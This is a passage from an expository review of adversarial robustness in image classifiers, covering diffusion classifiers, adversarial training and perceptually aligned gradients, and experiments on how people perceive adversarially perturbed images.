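| Zimmermann and colleagues' model | 95.04% | 0% |
| Best earlier generative classifier tested | 92.90% | 8.20% |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% |
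| Diffusion classifier with a clean-up step | 89.85% | 75.67% |
| Best adversarially trained network tested | 93.36% | 70.90% |

Before classification, the clean-up step changes each pixel by up to 8 to make the picture more likely under the diffusion model, regardless of its class. With this step, the classifier beat a network that had been trained on the same kind of attack. The gap was far wider for an attack that bends the picture slightly instead of changing its brightness. Under that attack, the diffusion classifier's accuracy was 89.45% and the adversarially trained network's was 2.93%.

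Gradient masking is a concern here too, and Chen and colleagues checked for it. The clean-up step normally takes five rounds, and computing exact gradients through all of them needed too much memory, so they attacked the full system using approximate gradients that ignore the step. With a single round they could compute both kinds, and accuracy under attack was 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with approximate ones. They also found that the gradients hardly varied from run to run. These checks are reassuring, but the 75.67% figure still comes from the approximate attack.

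That figure may be too high. Chen and colleagues note that the clean-up step is a form of purification, in which a diffusion model removes the perturbation before classification, and earlier robustness figures for purification have dropped under better attacks. In their tests, one earlier method fell from a reported 71.29% to 44.53%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an evaluation in which the robustness of diffusion-based purification dropped to 16.8% once the evaluators controlled its randomness. The plain diffusion classifier's 35.94% avoids this problem because standard attacks apply to it directly.

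*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) credits diffusion classifiers with adversarial robustness and with mistakes that resemble people's, but notes that the leading models on a standard robustness ranking still rely on adversarial training. It uses diffusion models to improve that training instead, partly because this adds no computation when the classifier runs. A diffusion classifier, by contrast, has to denoise the same picture many times to produce one label. Training a small conventional classifier on a diffusion model's internal features requires less computation. According to *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), this gives some robustness, though less than the best adversarially trained networks have.

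These evaluations measure how often attacks fail to change the label, not whether the successful attacks look like speckle or like a second class. Chen and colleagues derived the ideal diffusion classifier, which in effect compares the input with weighted averages of the real pictures in each class. Attacks on it should produce blends for the same reason that attacks on nearest-neighbour classifiers do. However, it also scored 100% under attack. That score is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the ideal model has the test photographs themselves among its stored examples.

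In ABS, the reconstruction is the best one available, so its response to a small change in the picture drops out of the gradient. A trained diffusion model's denoised picture is just the output of a large network, so its response stays in. If that response were negligible, the perturbation would again be the difference between two pictures, the input denoised as a cat and the input denoised as a dog. A large response can add the same sort of speckle that ordinary networks produce. Chen and colleagues found that their trained model made much larger denoising errors on adversarial examples than the ideal model did, which hints that attacks on the plain classifier exploit its flaws more than any real likeness between classes. The clean-up step may remove some of those flaws' effects, which would show in the roughly 73 photographs, out of 512, that the full system labels correctly until someone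 attacks them.

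## Why adversarial training makes perturbations resemble the target class

Generative classifiers produce blends because they score an input by comparing it with pictures of each class. Adversarial training also makes perturbations look like the target class, even on photographs, although it changes only the network's training examples, not its design.

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss L on the training pictures small. Adversarial training solves a harder problem:

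min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, δ a perturbation and ε the limit on its size. Researchers call this a min-max objective because the attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss, and the trainer chooses the weights to minimize that maximum. In practice, the program holds the weights fixed and uses projected gradient descent to find a δ that increases the loss for each picture in a batch. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, which keep their original labels, and repeats this for the next batch. With seven attack steps per picture, each update takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

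### A penalty on the length of the gradient

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximum has an exact solution. Let the score be F(x) = w · x + b and the label y be 1 or −1. The margin yF(x) is positive when the classifier is right, and the loss falls as the margin rises. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w · δ). With an L2 budget of ε, the attacker does the most damage by pointing δ straight against yw, which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖. The worst-case margin is therefore

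yF(x) − ε‖w‖

Adversarial training of a linear classifier is the same as ordinary training with ε times the length of the weight vector subtracted from every margin.

A weight on an uninformative pixel increases ‖w‖ without raising the margins on average, so adversarial training penalizes it. The derivative of ‖w‖ with respect to a weight w_i is w_i/‖w‖, so training pulls every such weight towards zero, and pulls the largest ones hardest. In the earlier example with two digit templates, both classifiers have margins of 50. A perturbation budget of 1 reduces the margins to 40 for the classifier without weights on uninformative pixels, and to −29 for the one with them.

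The same calculation shows what is left once the speckle has gone. If the loss has its minimum at some finite, nonzero w, setting its slope to zero gives

w / ‖w‖ = (m₁ − m₂) / (2ε)

where m₁ and m₂ are weighted averages of the training pictures in the two classes, and pictures with low margins count most. The input gradient of a linear classifier is w itself, so it is a picture of one class minus a picture of the other. With ε = 0, the equation only says that m₁ and m₂ are equal, which puts no constraint on how w looks.

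When the perturbation budget ε is small enough, a deep network's loss rises by roughly ε times the length of its gradient, even though the network is not linear. With such a budget, adversarial training therefore acts much like the gradient penalty Lyu and colleagues proposed.

### Useful speckle disappears too

The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues showed that some faint patterns carry information about the class. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed such patterns under an L-infinity budget of ε, which reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty pulls a weight toward zero equally hard however small the weight is, so a pixel whose correlation with the label is below about ε gets no weight.

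Tsipras and colleagues studied an example with one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Suppose there are 900 weak features, each averaging 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Each is almost useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 1/30 and gives the right answer about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.2 reverses the average, so a classifier that relies on it is wrong about 99.9% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this setting any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs has at most 19% accuracy under such an attack. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and is right 95% of the time.

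The same pattern appeared in a linear classifier that separated 5s from 7s. Adversarial training with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel cut the sum of the absolute weights from 41.1 to 13.7, and only pixels strongly correlated with the label kept any weight. Accuracy on the training digits rose from 13.7% to 76.1% under attack but fell from 98.4% to 94.1% without it. Ordinary training on a few strongly correlated pixels made the classifier even more robust, which supports the idea that the discarded pixels had made it vulnerable.

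### Large perturbations of photographs

Tsipras and colleagues then displayed the loss gradients of deep networks as images, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object.

They also ran projected gradient descent with a limit on the size of the change far larger than those used in training. With ordinary networks, the altered pictures looked like noisy versions of the originals. With robust networks, they took on features of another class and could often pass for examples of it. The limit was the same for both kinds of network, so the size of the change cannot explain the difference. Fading gradually from the original to the altered picture also gave a plausible series of intermediate images.

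Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. For each class, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution, which records the average value of each pixel and how pixels vary together, to the training photographs. A random draw from this distribution is a blurry patch of colour with roughly the right layout. They started from such a draw and took 60 gradient steps towards the chosen class. The results were varied and recognisable, although the ImageNet classifier they used was only 45% accurate.

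The budgets in both papers were generous:

| Experiment | L2 budget in training | L2 budget for the images |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, MNIST | 1.5 | 4 |
| Tsipras and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
| Tsipras and colleagues, ImageNet grouped into broad classes | 1 | 40 |
| Santurkar and colleagues, CIFAR-10 from seeds | 0.5 | 30 |
| Santurkar and colleagues, ImageNet from seeds | 3 | 40 |
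| Santurkar and colleagues, photographs pushed to a chosen class | 3.5 | 300 |

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so no two such pictures can be more than √150,528 ≈ 388 apart. A budget of 300 is therefore almost no limit, and even a budget of 40 allows every value to change by about 0.1, which is enough to paint in a new object. Images made with such large budgets show what raises a class score over a long path from the original photograph. The gradient at the photograph is better evidence about the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

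Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet pictures scored better than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, on one measure of quality and worse on another. The Inception Score is higher when a separate network labels the pictures confidently and the pictures cover many classes. Their pictures scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN and 331.9 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. Their pictures scored 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN. They suggested that their pictures were in effect adversarial examples that also raised the scoring network's confidence. If so, part of the high Inception Score came from patterns that influence networks more than people.

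A recognisable change may also involve something the classifier associates with the target class, such as the background, instead of the object itself. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier on only horses and zebras, with an L-infinity budget, and then perturbed zebra pictures towards the horse class. The classifier appeared to associate horses with blue sky, and the zebras did not turn into convincing horses. When they used a classifier trained with an L2 budget, the perturbations changed the animals' stripes and colour as intended.

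### Other ways to make a classifier robust

If robustness causes the effect, it should also appear in classifiers made robust without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs an ordinary network on each copy and averages the scores. With this averaging, one can guarantee that the label stays the same within a certain L2 distance of the input.

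For a linear score with weights w, noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel shifts the score by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖. Training a network to label noisy images correctly therefore favors small gradients, as adversarial training does.

Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet network with noise of σ = 0.5 and searched for perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 40, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The altered photographs resembled the target classes, as they did with an adversarially trained network. With an ordinary network, they looked like the originals with grain added. At σ = 0.25 the search tended to scatter features of the target across the image, while at σ = 1 it tended to produce a single instance of the target. Images generated from seeds often lacked overall coherence. For example, a "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping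 dishes.

Perturbations seem to start resembling the target class when a network is only slightly robust, long before it can withstand the usual attacks. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks with L-infinity budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The network trained at a budget of 1 had 4.5% accuracy under attacks of size 8, compared with 47.4% for the one trained at 8. Yet its gradients already followed the objects, and large perturbations turned cats into dogs and frogs into deer. This network was still somewhat robust, with 34.3% accuracy under attacks of size 4, compared with 0.01% for an ordinary network.

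Later work has found the effect in other settings. Sandoval-Segura (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, used the gradients of adversarially trained networks that label every pixel separately to fill in missing parts of photographs plausibly. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes networks whose output can never change faster than their input, trained with a loss from optimal transport theory. Their gradients point towards the closest real example of another class. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) compares 48 models under attacks that try to reconstruct faces from the training data. The more robust models generally had more recognisable gradients, and the gradients of adversarially trained models traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

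### Training for aligned gradients directly

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the experiment. They trained networks to have aligned gradients, without showing them any adversarial examples, and then measured their robustness. Their loss was

ordinary loss + λ × Σ over classes c of [ 1 − cosine(∇f_c(x), g(x, c)) ]

where f_c is the score for class c, g(x, c) is the direction that its gradient should have, and λ sets the strength of the second term. The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores the gradient's length, so the added term does not directly reward a short gradient.

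Nobody knows the correct g, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three pointed from the training picture towards a representative of the class: an arbitrary image, the class average or the nearest training picture. The fourth, computed with a diffusion model, was the direction that makes the picture more probable as a member of the class minus the direction that makes it more probable as a picture of any kind. By Bayes' theorem, this difference is the direction that makes the class more probable given the picture.

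These are the results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, under a standard collection of attacks called AutoAttack:

| Training method | Unaltered photographs | L2 budget 0.5 | L-infinity budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Towards one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Towards the nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
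| Direction from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

All four substitutes gave substantial robustness, and the diffusion direction came close to adversarial training under L2. Raising λ increased both alignment and robustness. At an L2 budget of 1, twice the budget used in L2 adversarial training, the diffusion version kept 30.4% accuracy, compared with 18.8% for the adversarially trained network. The method also outperformed adversarial training on a small vision transformer, with 61.0% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 43.0%.

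These results are strong evidence that robustness and alignment are linked, but they do not show which aspect of alignment matters. Pointing every gradient at one arbitrary dog or truck worked about as well as pointing it at the class average, and slightly better than using the nearest neighbour, even though an arbitrary truck is a poor guide to how a particular cat should change. All of these directions are smooth pictures without speckle, so a network trained to match any of them must lose most of the speckle in its own gradients. That may account for much of the gain from the three simple versions, while the diffusion direction's extra advantage could come from its better fit to each picture.

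### Gradients along the surface of natural images

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offered a geometric explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Natural images fill only a thin part of pixel space. The paper treats this part as a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Small steps along the surface lead to other plausible images, while steps at right angles to it lead away from natural images, for instance by adding grain.

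Any gradient can be split into a part along the surface and a part off it. Srinivas and colleagues call a model off-manifold robust if its output changes little under noise off the surface, compared with noise in all directions. For very small noise, this is the same thing as having a gradient along the surface. A noise vector u changes the output by ∇f · u, so with random noise of variance σ² the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². If the noise is only off the surface, it is σ²‖∇f_off‖². Dividing one by the other gives

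‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

which is the off-surface share of the gradient. A model that hardly responds to unnatural changes must have a small share, so the perturbations that change its label fastest are changes from one plausible image to another.

Robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that the off-surface part shrinks first because reducing it conflicts less with accuracy. A classifier has to respond to some changes along the surface to tell cats from dogs. There are no training pictures off the surface, so the classifier can become less sensitive to changes in those directions with almost no loss of accuracy.

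**The best possible classifier.** Srinivas and colleagues connect this to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows exactly how likely each picture is under each class. The gradient of its preference for "cat" over "dog" is

∇ log p(x | cat) − ∇ log p(x | dog)

If the background has nothing to do with the class, it contributes equally to both terms and cancels out. The remainder depends only on the parts of the picture that distinguish cats from dogs, which Srinivas and colleagues call the signal. They propose that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when the gradients lie along it.

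The classifiers in the two papers are optimal for different distributions, which explains the apparent conflict with Tsipras and colleagues, whose example has a Bayes-optimal classifier that relies on weak features and is easy to fool. The true class probabilities are undefined off the surface, so Srinivas and colleagues add noise to the data, which drowns out faint evidence. In the earlier bell-curve example, the optimal weight for a background pixel was three times the weight for a digit pixel (12 against 4). After adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both, it is about a four-hundredth of the digit pixel's weight (about 0.005 against 2).

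**Too much robustness**

Srinivas and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several robustness methods at increasing strengths. They used an autoencoder to estimate the surface on which natural images lie. To measure alignment, they compared each gradient with the direction that makes the image more probable for its class under a diffusion model. Their similarity measure was based on another network's responses.

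With little regularisation, the networks were more sensitive to noise off the surface than along it. Stronger training steadily reduced the off-surface sensitivity while sensitivity along the surface stayed about the same, and the gradients became more aligned. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the surface fell too, accuracy dropped steeply, and the alignment got worse. Every method tested produced the best alignment at an intermediate strength, and excessively robust networks on small ImageNet pictures showed the same decline.

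The definition of alignment partly explains this. Alignment depends on the share of the gradient that lies along the surface, so it can fall when training removes that part and leaves some of the off-surface part. The linear classifier has a simpler version of the limit. Once ε reaches half the distance between the two class averages, the best weights are all zero, so the gradient is zero too.

Srinivas and colleagues also added a letter A to MNIST digits as a distraction unrelated to the label. An adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was smaller for an ordinary network. The result supports their account, but they acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness. Their alignment measure also uses a diffusion model in place of the unknown optimal classifier.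 Nor does the account guarantee readable perturbations. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was robust within its perturbation budget, but Schott and colleagues could make little sense of its altered digits.

Researchers continue to use robust gradients to produce visible class features. Some diffusion-based image generators use a classifier's gradient at each step to steer the picture towards a class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reported better pictures with a robust classifier than with an ordinary one, and *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses adversarial training for the same purpose. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to measure distances between images, so that the path from one class to another passes through plausible pictures.

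### Recognisable pictures from ordinary models

Classifiers can also produce readable pictures without adversarial training. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got them from ordinary models by changing how they searched for a picture. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. Adjusting pixels directly to match a description produces a picture that scores high but looks like noise.

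Fort and Whitaker instead built the picture as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers at once. At each of 100 steps, they averaged the gradient over 32 randomly shifted and noisy copies of the picture and three CLIP models. This produced recognisable pictures of volcanoes, city streets and flags. When they removed only the layers, the pictures had some structure but were not coherent.

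They have no complete theory of why the layers help, but a simple calculation explains part of it. One value in a coarse layer controls a whole block of pixels, say 16 by 16, so its gradient is the sum of 256 pixel slopes. That sum is 256 times a single slope if all the slopes have the same size and sign, but typically only about 16 times if the signs are random. The coarse layers therefore respond much more strongly to broad shapes than to speckle, and the search reaches a readable picture before much speckle builds up.

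The model stays the same and still gives high scores to unreadable pictures. Fort and Whitaker describe the images that match a given description as a mixture of interpretable and noise-like pictures, and their search finds the interpretable ones. This fits Menn and colleagues' finding that averaging many perturbations reveals shapes hidden in the noise. It also means that a readable image is good evidence about the classifier only when the search itself does not favor broad shapes. Fort and Whitaker's evidence is a selection of pictures, the quality varied between runs, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

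A classifier can have readable gradients and still be much less robust than it appears. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, "ensemble everything everywhere", feeds a network noisy copies of the input at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. A search towards "cat" from a blank image produced cat-like features, and the defence appeared to withstand strong attacks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions were masking the gradients.

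They replaced the combining rule with a plain average, attacked that version and transferred the resulting images to the real one. They also averaged each gradient over many random runs. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8, accuracy was 62% under AutoAttack and 11% under this attack. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 48% and 14%. Some of the successful perturbations were readable, including one that turned a cat into a dog, but others were not.

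Ganz and colleagues' networks were both aligned and robust. The two results probably differ partly because of how researchers test for alignment. The test searches from a blank image and adds up hundreds of steps, so consistent shapes accumulate while speckle that varies from step to step tends to cancel. A classifier can pass this test and still have a steep, meaningless slope right next to a photograph, where an attacker limited to small changes will find it. Ganz and colleagues trained the gradient at the photographs, which makes such slopes less likely.

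## What people see in noise-like and class-blending images

Krotov and Hopfield, Schott and colleagues, and Tsipras and colleagues all judged by eye how their altered images looked. Other researchers have shown similar images to people who had no part in making them and recorded what they chose.

Someone who looks at an altered photograph of a dog may notice nothing unusual, see a dog through grain, or see a different animal. Asking people whether the photograph is the same as the original tests whether they notice the change, and asking them to name the animal tests whether they see a different class. Neither test detects a weaker effect, in which two copies of the photograph both clearly show a dog but one looks very slightly more like a cat.

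### Pictures flashed for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, tried to make adversarial examples that fool people. They could not compute the gradient of a brain, so they attacked ten different ImageNet networks at once, reasoning that a perturbation that fools them all may also fool a person. They added a layer before the networks to blur the outer parts of the picture, roughly as the eye does. Each pixel could change by up to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is enough to see on a screen.

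The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that cut short further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons. Each session covered cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. People make mistakes even on unaltered pictures when they see them so briefly, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

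A perturbation might lower accuracy just by making the picture harder to see. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same picture. The flipped perturbation has the same pixel changes, and so the same size under every norm, but the changes no longer line up with the object. It fooled two test networks at most 1.5% of the time, compared with 57% to 89% for the upright version. Another possible control is to add the perturbation to a different picture, which also breaks the alignment.

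Most participants did worse with the upright perturbation than with either comparison:

| Pictures | Participants | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with the flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) includes the same experiment and gives its effect size. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

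The flipped control does not rule out the possibility that upright perturbations cause errors by hiding features of the source class. By the shortest-step rule, a perturbation removes evidence for the source class as well as adding evidence for the target. An upright perturbation can blur the outline of a dog's ears, while the flipped one blurs a patch of lawn, so people would make more mistakes with the upright version even if it added no cat features. Veerabadran and colleagues found a hint of this when they gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. People still made more errors with the upright perturbation (13.5% compared with 8.9%), and the researchers accept that hidden detail may explain part of the original effect.

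Elsayed and colleagues also perturbed images that belonged to neither of the two classes participants could choose from. For example, they perturbed a picture of an airplane towards "cat" or "dog", with a slightly larger budget of 40, and asked participants which of the two animals it showed. Participants chose the target more than half the time in all three class groups, most often with spiders and snakes. Because an airplane has no cat or dog features to erase, the perturbation must have added something that favoured the target. The bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in slow ones.

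When people looked for longer, the original class was obvious in most of the pictures. One exception was a cat that still looked like a dog, although its long white whiskers and the original outline of its head were visible. This class-blending example came from ordinary networks. The researchers noticed that a cat looked more dog-like as they attacked more networks together, which fits Menn and colleagues' finding that averaging over networks brings out recognisable shapes.

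### Which of these two looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the perturbation budget to 2, 4, 8 or 16. They showed online participants two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more cat-like. Because both copies showed the same object, participants could not use the object itself to choose between them.

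They ran three versions, with about 100 people for each class or pair of classes:

| The two copies | Participants | Choices of the predicted copy, above the 50% expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| One pushed towards the photograph's own class, the other away from it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| One pushed towards another class, the other with the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
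| One pushed towards another class, the other towards a third class | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

Each comparison makes up for a weakness in the others. Which of two cats is more cat-like is a natural question, but people might simply choose the sharper copy. The mirrored perturbation changes the image by exactly as much as the upright one. The upright one looked more distorted, and people might have chosen on that basis, but a follow-up experiment indicated that they did not.

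The comparison with a third class most directly tests whether people simply pick the more distorted copy. Participants saw the same kind of pair under two questions. For example, they chose which omelette looked more like a cat in one block and which looked more like a truck in another. Someone who always picks the more distorted copy gives the same answer to both questions, so only one answer matches the networks' and the person scores 50% overall. Participants scored above 50%, so their answers depended on which class the question named. The weakness is that the question is odd, and people may interpret it in different ways.

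The effect was very small. At a budget of 2, people chose the predicted copy 52% of the time in this last version, while a network that wasn't used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. When people only had to name the object in a single altered picture, they made few errors even at a budget of 16. People therefore see the original class in these pictures, perhaps with some grain, and lean slightly towards the target when forced to compare.

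People may not respond to speckle from every network. Veerabadran and colleagues attacked six networks together and required each perturbation to keep working when the picture was rotated, shifted or resized. Both steps are forms of averaging, so they should bring out shapes, which do seem to matter. In a further experiment, 396 people compared perturbations from two types of network at a budget of 16. They preferred perturbations from self-attention networks, which let distant parts of the picture influence each other directly, to those from convolutional networks by 10 to 13 points more than chance. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the copy whose perturbation had more edges, though the correlation was weak (0.16).

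### The same budget from standard and robust networks

In both of those studies, the perturbations came mainly from networks with ordinary training. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared such perturbations with ones from adversarially trained networks, using the same architecture (ResNet-50) and L2 budget for both. "ANNs" are artificial neural networks, and a "wormhole" is the paper's term for a short path in pixel space from an image that people place in one class to an image they place in another.

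The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds with no mask, and participants then chose from nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The pictures were 224 by 224 pixels with brightness values between 0 and 1, and the main results are for an L2 budget of 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance, and random noise of size 30 hardly affects what people report. The researchers used easy pictures of circles and triangles to estimate how often each person answered at random through carelessness, and corrected for it.

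Perturbations meant only to move the label away from the original class had almost no effect on people when they came from the standard network. When they came from a network trained at an L2 budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original class. This effect doesn't depend on a very brief flash, since it changed little when the pictures were shown for between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

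Gaziv and colleagues tested whether the 90% error rate could be explained by the pictures becoming unrecognisable and people guessing. They perturbed each picture towards one particular label. Guessing would have spread the wrong answers over the other eight labels, at around 11% each, but people chose the target label about 60% of the time. The standard network's perturbations produced no shift towards the target. This result can be interpreted without a flipped control, because damage alone would not lead people to choose "crab" for one copy of a dog picture and "bird" for another.

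The researchers also tried adding a second class more simply, by fading the original towards a real photograph from the target class until the change reached the budget. Typical photographs are 130 apart, so a change of 30 gives a mixture of roughly 77% original and 23% new photograph. This did not make people report the target class more often. People shown a dog with a faint overlay of a real bird still report a dog, whereas a robust network's perturbation of the same size often makes them report a bird. The robust network adapts the change to the picture, for instance by reusing an existing outline, so it uses less of the budget on details that do not affect the answer.

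Networks given robust training at a budget of 1 were less effective than those trained at 3, and training at 10 gave weaker disruption for the same size of change. This resembles Srinivas and colleagues' finding that gradients are most readable at an intermediate strength of robust training. People needed a perturbation roughly twice as large as a separately trained robust network did for the same amount of disruption.

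The effect depended little on the starting picture. Targeted perturbations worked 51% of the time on pictures of the same animals from a different source, and 55% of the time on arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media.

### Why equal length does not mean equal visibility

A stroke and a speckle can have the same L2 size on a photograph, just as they can on an MNIST digit. Speckle with an L2 size of 30, spread evenly over the photograph's 150,528 values, changes each one by 30/√150,528 ≈ 0.077, or about 20 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, with random signs. A straight stroke 10 pixels wide and 120 pixels long covers 1,200 pixels, or 3,600 values. If it changes each value by 0.5, its L2 size is also √(3,600 × 0.25) = 30. The stroke runs across more than half the width of the picture.

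If we crudely model the eye as averaging over patches of 10 by 10 pixels, the random grain mostly cancels, leaving an average change of about 0.0077 per patch. Inside the stroke, all the changes have the same sign, so the average stays at 0.5, about 65 times as much. Real vision is more complicated, in ways that a norm doesn't measure. Elsayed and colleagues point out that resolution falls off away from the centre of gaze, so fine detail at the edge of a picture can be invisible, and that a small change may look larger in a dark area than in a bright one.

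Two perturbations of equal length can look very different, but even a clearly visible one may not change the class people see. An obvious stroke on a picture of a dog would not make anyone mistake the dog for a bird. To change the class people report, a perturbation must be visible and arranged like part of another class.

A small perturbation can help people recognize an image when larger changes do not. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used robust networks to raise the score of the correct class instead of lowering it. They showed 62 people photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. Accuracy was 75% on the original photographs and 84% after a perturbation with an L2 budget of 20. Three standard photo-enhancement tools, which adjust contrast and lighting, made average L2 changes of 26, 43 and 106 and did not significantly affect accuracy. Brightening every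 pixel value by 0.27 would also be an L2 change of about 106, and the animal would look the same in brighter light.

Talbot and colleagues also tested whether the enhanced pictures could help people learn. Novices learned to tell four species of moth apart and were tested only on unaltered photographs. Those who had trained on ordinary photographs got 47% right, where guessing gives 25%. Those who had seen enhanced photographs early in training, with the enhancement gradually reduced, got 58%. Because the benefit carried over to unaltered photographs, the network must have done more than add artificial marks. For example, it visibly enlarged the spots on one species' wings, which are a real feature of that moth. Enhancement can also work by removing a competing class. In one animal photograph, the network nearly erased some buffalo standing behind an antelope.

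### Changes that people may not notice

Few of these studies tested whether people could detect the perturbation. A limited exception is the 2025 study *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, which used robust and standard networks as models of human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Before relying on the smallest perturbations, with a budget of 5, the researchers ran a pilot discrimination test and found that these perturbations were below the level at which people detect noise.

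A perturbation can also strongly affect the brain while being barely visible. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects, in three macaques. On one day they showed the animals natural pictures and recorded from typically ten sites, each picking up several neurons. Overnight they fitted a robust network to predict those responses, then used its gradients to perturb new pictures so that one chosen site would respond more and the other sites' responses would stay the same. The next day they showed the animals the perturbed pictures.

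At one site, ordinary pictures produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, and the perturbed versions averaged 514. Activity at the other sites changed much less. The researchers found the perturbations nearly imperceptible. Each perturbation was specific to its own picture, and the network predicted that adding one fixed perturbation to every picture would have no net effect. This is another reason to expect a perturbation to lose its effect when it is added to a different image.

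The experiment steered neurons, but the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot, so we can't tell from it whether anything looked different to them. The researchers suggest that many patterns of activity in this area may correspond to much the same percept, and they leave the question of behaviour to later work.

Successful steering also does not prove that a robust network sorts pictures the way an animal does. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) measured, picture by picture, how strongly a network's activity and a monkey's neurons favour one class over another. The correlation between two monkeys was 0.57, while 43 standard networks had an average correlation of 0.29 with the monkeys. Adversarially trained networks did no better, although they agreed closely with one another. This is compatible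 with successful steering, because a network fitted to a neuron can predict which small changes excite it and still rank natural photographs differently. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) draws a similar distinction in its title.

### Digits made to divide people

Krotov and Hopfield had judged that their digits near a classifier's boundary looked ambiguous to people. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested on a large scale whether such digits do, in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. To make their pictures, they searched either for a digit to which a single classifier gave equal probabilities for two classes, such as 3 and 7, or for a controversial stimulus, a picture that one classifier confidently labels "3" and another confidently labels "7".

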